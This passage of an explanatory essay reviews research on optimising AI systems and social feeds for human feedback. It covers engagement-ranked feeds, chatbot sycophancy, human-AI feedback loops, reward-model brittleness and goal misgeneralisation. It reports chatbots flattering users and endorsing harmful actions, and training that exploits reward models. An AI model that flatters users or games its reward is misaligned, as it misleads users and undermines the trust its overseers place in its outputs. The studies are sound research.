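Shortly after OpenAI withdrew its update, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Anthropic's 2026 study of how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance suggests that sycophancy remains common in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions (quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, 3 May 2026).

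An average over all subjects would hide those two rates, much as a good average score hid how the chatbot treated susceptible users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Few answers about spirituality or relationships can be checked automatically, so the rates depend heavily on what Anthropic counts as sycophantic. The rates also describe a finished product, so they can't show how much of the behaviour came from users' reactions, paid raters or earlier stages of training.

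## What have feeds ranked by engagement shown?

Social media feeds offer a longer record than chatbots of the effects of optimising for people's behaviour. Critics say that ranking by engagement changes what people see, serves them badly and changes what they believe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people might like a feed just as much when it shows them angrier posts, and might dislike one that doesn't change their beliefs.

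### Why a click can misreport what someone wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of online feeds. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. The company in the model only wants its users to be happy, but it can still fail them because it sees how long they stay and not how much they value that time.

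Each user has considered preferences, based on how a session compares with other uses of the time, and impulsive ones, based only on the item on the screen. If that item is tempting enough, the user moves on to the next one without deciding whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered preferences as what the user really wants.

A session then has two parts. At first the user is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Each of these items is worth v on average and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing but still cost W each. The user keeps watching as long as each item happens to be tempting, which has probability p. On average, this gives

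items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as a feed becomes more tempting, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item is tempting (p) | Items watched while interested | Items watched afterwards | Total | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
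| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

The company sees sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly disappears. It could also have got eight-item sessions by making the content more interesting. With q = 0.875 and no temptation, the user watches eight items and gets a net value of 8 instead of 2. The company can't tell from session length alone whether it has made the content more interesting or more tempting.

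Temptation isn't always bad in this model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the net value rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls, reaching zero only at about p = 0.9.

In this model, return visits are a somewhat better signal than session length because users decide whether to open the app based on their considered preferences. But a return visit shows only that the net value is above zero, so users with a net value of 5 or 1 would both come back. The model also leaves out that real people open apps on impulse. It shows how engagement could mislead a well-meaning company, but measuring how often this happens requires data.

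### Hurried choices and biased rankings

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether an algorithm becomes more biased when it learns from hurried choices. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation came with a randomly assigned name, which signalled the recommender's race and gender but held no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this wasn't much time and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty.

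Agan and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. The difference was 3.1 percentage points when they were in a hurry and 1.4 points when they weren't. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others on average, and the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

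In a second experiment, with 753 white men, participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the measured preference was slightly smaller under time pressure. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones.

An algorithm can enlarge a bias that is barely visible in people's choices. Suppose people click on 21% of films recommended by their own group and 18% of the rest, and nothing else distinguishes the films. The preference would be hard to notice by watching one person choose. But an algorithm that sorts films by predicted clicks averages away the random variation and keeps the consistent difference, so it ranks every film recommended by a person's own group above all the others. The algorithm can do the same with a difference that arose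 by chance in its training data, which may explain part of the second result.

Agan and colleagues also compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns largely from what people do while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users in a survey said they chose friends more carefully. For the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post, while interviewers noted the friend's apparent race.

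Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions shown to 436 of these users, and could rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, posts from friends of the user's own religion also ranked higher in News Feed, by 1.11 places. They detected no bias in the friend suggestions there, but that estimate was imprecise.

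Whether News Feed amplified a bias depends on the baseline. In a smaller group of American users, people of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. The feed was therefore more biased than users' stated wishes but less biased than their behaviour. Behaviour is an imperfect baseline, though, because people can react only to posts they have seen.

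The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence about haste than the first film experiment, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways and their inner workings are secret. The researchers also measured preferences differently for each algorithm, asking users how much they wanted to see a post but how familiar they were with a suggested friend.

### What people see

Researchers usually study the effect of engagement ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The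 users then answered questions about these tweets, which were presented in random order.

The table shows how much the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet chosen by the algorithm angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
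|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt slightly worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Readers also reported a little more happiness across all tweets, so the ranking didn't favour only unpleasant emotions. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tweets instead of relying on users' ratings, so it probably doesn't just reflect how users interpret their opponents' tweets.

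A later study of the same platform, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), compared the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred users in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27.3% and 21.5%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of liberal posts was only about one point higher in the algorithmic feed.

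Ranking algorithms can also reduce unwanted content, as they did on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and less uncivil content.

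There is therefore good evidence that ranking changes what people see, but the direction of the change depends on the platform and the kind of content. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of engagement, because commercial rankings also use other signals and rules, so they differ from chronological feeds in more than their use of clicks.

### Whether people want what they see

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see the tweets each feed showed them, the engagement-based feed did only a tiny bit better than the chronological feed overall, and worse on political tweets. This fits the idea that people can spend more time on something without valuing it more.

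This evidence doesn't show that the whole feed served people badly, and other evidence that it did is weak. Agan and colleagues found that News Feed tended to rank posts higher when users wanted to see them. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks and found that switching in either direction had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Engagement seems to match what people say they want only roughly, and poorly for politics on Twitter.

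Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 that the user had judged. This feed was less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-based one, and less partisan. But it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostile tweets about the reader's own side were also rarer than in the engagement-based feed, while hostile tweets about the other side were about as common. People's feelings towards the two sides didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

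This drawback may arise partly from the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

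Haste may explain only some of people's bias towards their own group. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that users' stated preferences favoured people of their own race or religion less than the engagement-based ranking did. On Twitter, however, ranking by what users said they wanted increased the share of content from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly a considered preference. If so, giving people time to think can reduce impulsive errors, but a bias that they endorse on reflection will remain in the signal.

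Companies rarely know users' stated preferences for more than a few posts. Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to learn where people's clicks differ from their stated preferences, and adjusting the ranking of all similar posts to match. They did not test this on a live feed.

### Whether feeds change what people believe

In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes were not significantly different over three months. Related experiments in the same collaboration with Meta reduced posts from like-minded sources or reshared posts. These didn't change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. Garcia (2023), in the commentary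 *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, says the collaboration's results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing the algorithm.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, about a tenth of what people normally saw.

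In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In another with 529 people, it added more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, but the confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Changing the feed also affected people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

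These results are compatible with those from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of content in an algorithmic feed, while Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking. Replacing it brought more political content but, on Facebook, less incivility, and the effects of those changes could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore increase hostility partly by promoting politics as a subject. Removing the hostile posts didn't significantly change how often people liked or reposted posts, though the experiments could have missed a small effect.

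Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's ranking algorithm on as well as off. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, and among them, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that comparison included about three times as many people. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

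Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them. After switching it on, 11.7% of people followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the same accounts, so their chronological feed contains much of what the algorithm promoted. If the same happens on Facebook and Instagram, switching off the algorithm there could have had little effect on attitudes even if the algorithm had influenced them earlier. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from other users in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

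It's also unclear how much of the shift came from optimising for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, so another company could rank by engagement and get a different political result. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small by the usual conventions, but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing.

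There is some evidence that feeds can change political opinions, but little evidence that switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes polarisation within a few months. Experiments that switch users' feeds could miss effects on society as a whole. If people write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes such posts, moving a few thousand users to a chronological feed doesn't change what everyone else writes, so those users still see angrier posts.

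### What carries over to chatbots

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also applies if each item is a chatbot's message instead of a post or video. A longer conversation, like those on the companion app Chai, could again mean either that the user is getting more out of it or that they find it harder to stop.

The findings on haste suggest that developers should give more weight to reactions that take some thought, such as a programmer's decision to keep a piece of code. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a chatbot on hurried judgements and another on unhurried judgements of the same answers.

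But the Twitter audit shows that considered approval also has a problem. When users said which tweets they wanted, they chose fewer that attacked their own side and about as many that attacked the other. A chatbot trained on careful ratings could likewise learn to withhold criticism that its users don't want to hear.

The measured effects of feeds on political opinion are a poor guide to the effects chatbots will have. A chatbot can write a new reply for each user instead of choosing among posts people have written, as a feed does, so training could push it further towards whatever that user rewards. But part of the effect on X seems to have come from the accounts people went on to follow, and an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent.

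## Do the errors return to the people who gave the feedback?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on choices like the frightened son's, and it starts telling more families that warfarin is nothing to worry about. Some of them believe it. If they later rate answers about blood thinners, they may pick the reassuring one because they now think it's correct, and the developer then trains the next version on their ratings.

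For this loop to occur, people's errors have to get into a system, its outputs have to change people's judgements, and those judgements have to become training data. Whether an error grows depends on how much of it comes back after a full round. One point of error becomes about six after ten rounds if each round multiplies it by 1.2, but shrinks to about a tenth of a point if each round multiplies it by 0.8. Researchers have tested all three steps, but mostly in separate experiments, and they have studied repeated retraining mainly without people.

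### Sad faces and happy faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first two links together. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was strongest at the start (57% in the first quarter of the trials) and mostly faded with practice.

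The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

Next, a new group of 50 people did the task alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their initial answers also shifted over time, with the share of "more sad" rising from 51% in the first 50 sets to 61% in the last 50, even though they gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set.

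For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets themselves. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. When another 50 people saw those answers, their own judgements did not change significantly, and they switched in only 11% of disagreements. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing.

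| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in the first 50 sets | "More sad" in the last 50 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 51% | 61% |
| The network's | A person's | 51% | 55% |
| People's | An AI's | 49% | 55% |
| People's | A person's | no significant change | no significant change |

The network therefore influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people gave more weight to an AI. But the experiment covers only one pass of the feedback loop. The people who became more biased had not supplied the training data, and no second network learned from their answers.

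### Why the network was more biased than its teachers

A classifier like this one gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, no matter how small the difference. The table uses invented numbers to show how that can enlarge a bias.

| Kind of set | Share of all sets | People answer "sad" | Network answers "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Clearly happy | 25% | 20% | 0% |
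| Hard to tell | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| All sets | 100% | 53% | 75% |

When a set is hard to judge, "sad" is always the best prediction of a person's answer, even though people say it only 56% of the time. The network therefore answers "sad" for every such set. If it gave each answer as often as people do, its overall share of "sad" answers would stay at 53%. Always choosing the most likely answer has the same effect as lowering the temperature in the chess experiment.

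Random errors make the problem worse because they leave less information in the labels for the network to learn from. Participants in the face task were right only 63% of the time. To test whether these errors mattered, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels, with 3% switched to create a bias towards "sad". The network's answers had the same three-point bias as the labels. When it was trained on random labels with that same bias, it answered "sad" every time. No strategy predicts such labels better than always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time.

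So random errors can do damage even though they favour neither answer. If they hide most of the useful information in the labels, a small systematic error can decide the outcome.

### Accurate AI, and bias that people notice

The loop can also correct people's errors. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. The participants worked with three programs: one was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large random errors. Again, people answered before seeing the program's estimate.

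People's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they used the accurate program, and their tendency to overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points when they used the biased one. The third program, which made random errors, produced no significant bias. In follow-up experiments, people used only one program, and for longer. The accurate program reduced their error by 3.6 points, and the biased one gave them a bias of about five points, a fifth of the program's own bias. Participants in the main experiment thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two programs influenced them about equally.

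The researchers found a similar effect with pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot did not determine how long any of these changes last.

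People may resist a bias they can see. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly, but pushed back when the bias was extreme. If that holds more widely, an error could grow only until people notice it, and small errors would be the hardest to catch.

### Flattery and real quarrels

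Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts between people, which often have more at stake than judging faces and no clear right answer. They first compared 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, with human judgements. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

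The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. A typical model took a clear position in only about 1,430 of 6,560 cases, so it endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten. These models are older, and current models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

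The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a supportive reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Unlike in the face experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

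None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues say participants often took neutral replies as agreement. It's also unclear how often the supportive chatbot misled people about their real conflicts, because some participants may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error, since a crowd had already judged them.

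### When the preference becomes a rating

Participants rated the supportive replies about 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A developer that trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this preference by having 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Three of the researchers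 had also worked on the experiment with warmer chatbots.

If the other two chatbots had split the remaining votes evenly, the sycophantic one would have about a 71% chance of beating either of them under the Bradley–Terry formula. This preference is about as strong as the invented one in the warfarin example, which strong optimisation pressure turned into a near-certainty. But choosing a chatbot after a short conversation isn't the same as rating one answer, and some of the support the sycophantic chatbot gave people may have been deserved.

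The loop could strengthen such a preference. Raters who lean towards agreement may like a flattering answer even when they know it's wrong. A rater who has been convinced by the chatbot will also think the answer is accurate, so asking her to rate accuracy instead of appeal would no longer catch the error. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but they did not train a model on their participants' ratings.

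### Effects over several weeks

A longer experiment found little sign that flattery makes people's judgement steadily worse. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

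The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect, compared with the neutral one, on people's intellectual humility, how favourably they compared themselves with the average person, or how certain they were of their views. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that the critical chatbot may account for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured, although the two teams asked about different outcomes.

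People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with others.

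The judgements that the researchers measured changed little, which would limit how much new error the feedback loop adds to the data. But people kept liking the flattering chatbot, so their ratings would continue to reward it.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes another longer study, in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to use different types of chatbot for four weeks. They found no significant effect of chatbot type. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have been lonelier to begin with.

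Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI errors in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers that AI models gave, but they may have done so because they were moving towards the true outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also compared the post-launch forecasts, which were from early 2023, with answers from models that did not exist yet, such as GPT-4o. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people rely on a chatbot every day.

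### How changed judgements get into the data

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the third link directly by asking 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw labels that GPT-4 or Llama had suggested. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They worked no faster than those who worked alone but felt more confident.

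AI models scored higher when the researchers used these labels as the correct answers than when they used labels from people who had worked alone. Each label needed the support of three out of five people, but a majority vote can't remove an influence that all five share. A developer who used such labels could mistake people's growing agreement with a model for an improvement in the model.

In this experiment, people saw the suggestion while they worked. The full loop would often need a longer-lasting influence, such that a conversation with a chatbot affects how someone rates a different answer days later. Glickman and Sharot showed, within a single session, that an influence can carry over to the next set of faces.

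### What happens over repeated rounds

A one-session experiment can't show how large an error will be after several rounds of training. It doesn't measure how many people whose judgement changed will later give feedback, or whether the change will last until then. Developers may also filter the feedback, add fresh data or change the reward between versions. The effects of these choices appear only when someone trains the next model.

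*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* states that biases compound, making each new model more distorted than the last. Experiments on repeated training don't support this as a general rule. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When the new model was trained only to imitate those outputs, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. With training on free-form documents, for instance, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

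Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each version to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits such as superstitious optimism often kept growing when each round started from the latest version, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the chatbot that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time is trained in rounds, and raters always prefer the agreeing answer 60–40. Each round applies mild pressure (β = 1) and penalizes drift from the model at the start of that round.

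| Round | Starting from the latest version | Restarting from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 59% | 39% |
| 5 | 76% | 39% |
| 10 | 96% | 39% |

Ten mild rounds in a row have the same effect as one round with ten times the pressure. The error grows even though the raters never change. If using the chatbot also strengthened their preference, the error would grow faster in the middle column and start to rise in the last one.

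Roe and colleagues had no people in their loop and instead assumed that users would always prefer the more recent model's answers. Real users might object as a trait became extreme, and the strongest cases often produced short, repetitive sentences that people might not like. The preference experiments covered only four traits, which did not include sycophancy.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled what happens when people and a chatbot both learn from each other. Each person receives noisy but unbiased evidence about some quantity. The chatbot learns from everyone's beliefs, and each person then learns from the chatbot without realising that its answer already includes their own belief. They count the same evidence twice, and the chatbot learns from the result. The outcome depends on

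(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. Up to a value of one, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above one, they become confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

Nobody in this model starts with a systematic error, but the loop turns early random errors into a shared mistake that new evidence can't correct. However, the threshold is easy to cross only if the chatbot gives each person a fixed weight, regardless of how many people there are. If it divided a total weight of one equally among them, the value would be λ₂, and the group would reach the truth as long as people trusted the chatbot no more than their own evidence.

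Other simulations show that the error in a feedback loop can level off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that is retrained on outcomes its own decisions influence. Its error grew from zero to about 0.2 on a probability scale, then settled there. Mixing people with AI systems may also help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and variety.

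Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, variety started to fall, or began to fall faster, after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

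Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because other changes at the time of an update could have had the same effect. A drop in the variety of people's messages also doesn't show that their beliefs became less accurate. The researchers suggest randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies. Such experiments could show how the replies change people, but testing the whole loop would also require training new models on those people's feedback.

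## Are systems trained on surrogates brittle in new conditions?

Developers collect feedback in one set of conditions and then release their systems into others. A chatbot that learned from short typed questions may later have to summarise a hospital file or operate a pharmacy's software. A system is *brittle* if its behaviour gets much worse when conditions differ from those in which the surrogate was collected. The surrogate is not necessarily the cause, since systems trained on a correct reward can fail in the same way. Recent models also handle unfamiliar tasks far better than earlier ones did.

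### Three separate problems

The chatbot that advises families about warfarin could become unreliable for three different reasons.

The reward model may misjudge answers that differ from the ones raters compared. If raters saw only short paragraphs, its score for a long table of drug interactions is little better than a guess. Training may then favour such tables whether or not they are accurate.

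The chatbot's behaviour may also be specific to the contexts used in training. It may always mention the bleeding risk in a chat but fail to check for it when a pharmacy connects it to software that renews prescriptions. This can happen even if the reward model scored every training answer correctly.

Finally, there may be no second signal to show that the surrogate no longer reflects the goal. Suppose the chatbot gains a new group of users for whom reassurance is more often wrong. If they like reassurance as much as the old users did, and the company tracks only thumbs-up clicks, its figures will look as good as before.

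### Rewording an answer

A reward model should rank two answers the same way after someone rewords them without changing their meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten leading reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers from a standard test, changed each pair in up to 28 ways, and counted how often the models still scored the better answer higher. The changes ranged from paraphrases and typing errors to rows of quotation marks.

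All the models became less accurate, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance. In the test's mathematics problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the high original score depended partly on formatting.

Plain paraphrasing lowered accuracy less than the other changes did. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, the drop was 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the subject, compared with 9 to 22 points for the other changes. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may also have slightly altered the meaning. Fein and colleagues found a related weakness in newer reward models with their padding test.

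Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They added a penalty to the training objective,

α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

where r is the score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often each model ranked the better answer higher, before and after the researchers changed the text.

| Subject | Standard reward model | Reward model with the penalty |
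|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the model steadier, even under changes it had never seen in training, such as an instruction to ignore part of the text. It also reduced accuracy somewhat on the original answers, and on safety the model did slightly worse than the standard one even on the altered answers. When the researchers used the two models to select a chatbot's answers or train on them, the steadier one led to answers that a language model judged better in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured those answers.

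Human judgement is not clearly the cause of this brittleness. Wu and colleagues point out that translation programs and sentiment classifiers also fail under small changes to their input, though they don't learn from people's preferences between answers. Reward models are more vulnerable for two practical reasons. Human comparisons are expensive, so the training sets are small and easy to overfit. Training a model against a reward model also pushes it toward whatever answers the reward model overrates, which is how the answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments got worse while their scores rose.

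A reward model can also stay fairly accurate on new material. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It correctly predicted 75.8% of people's choices for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles. Raters also agree with each other less often about the news summaries, which may explain the whole drop.

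### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The clearest demonstrations that a system's behaviour can depend on its training context come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

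The agent had kept its skill but was acting as though it had a different goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, such as dying or getting stuck. To make the distinction exact, they ask whether the agent's path τ is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents or under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

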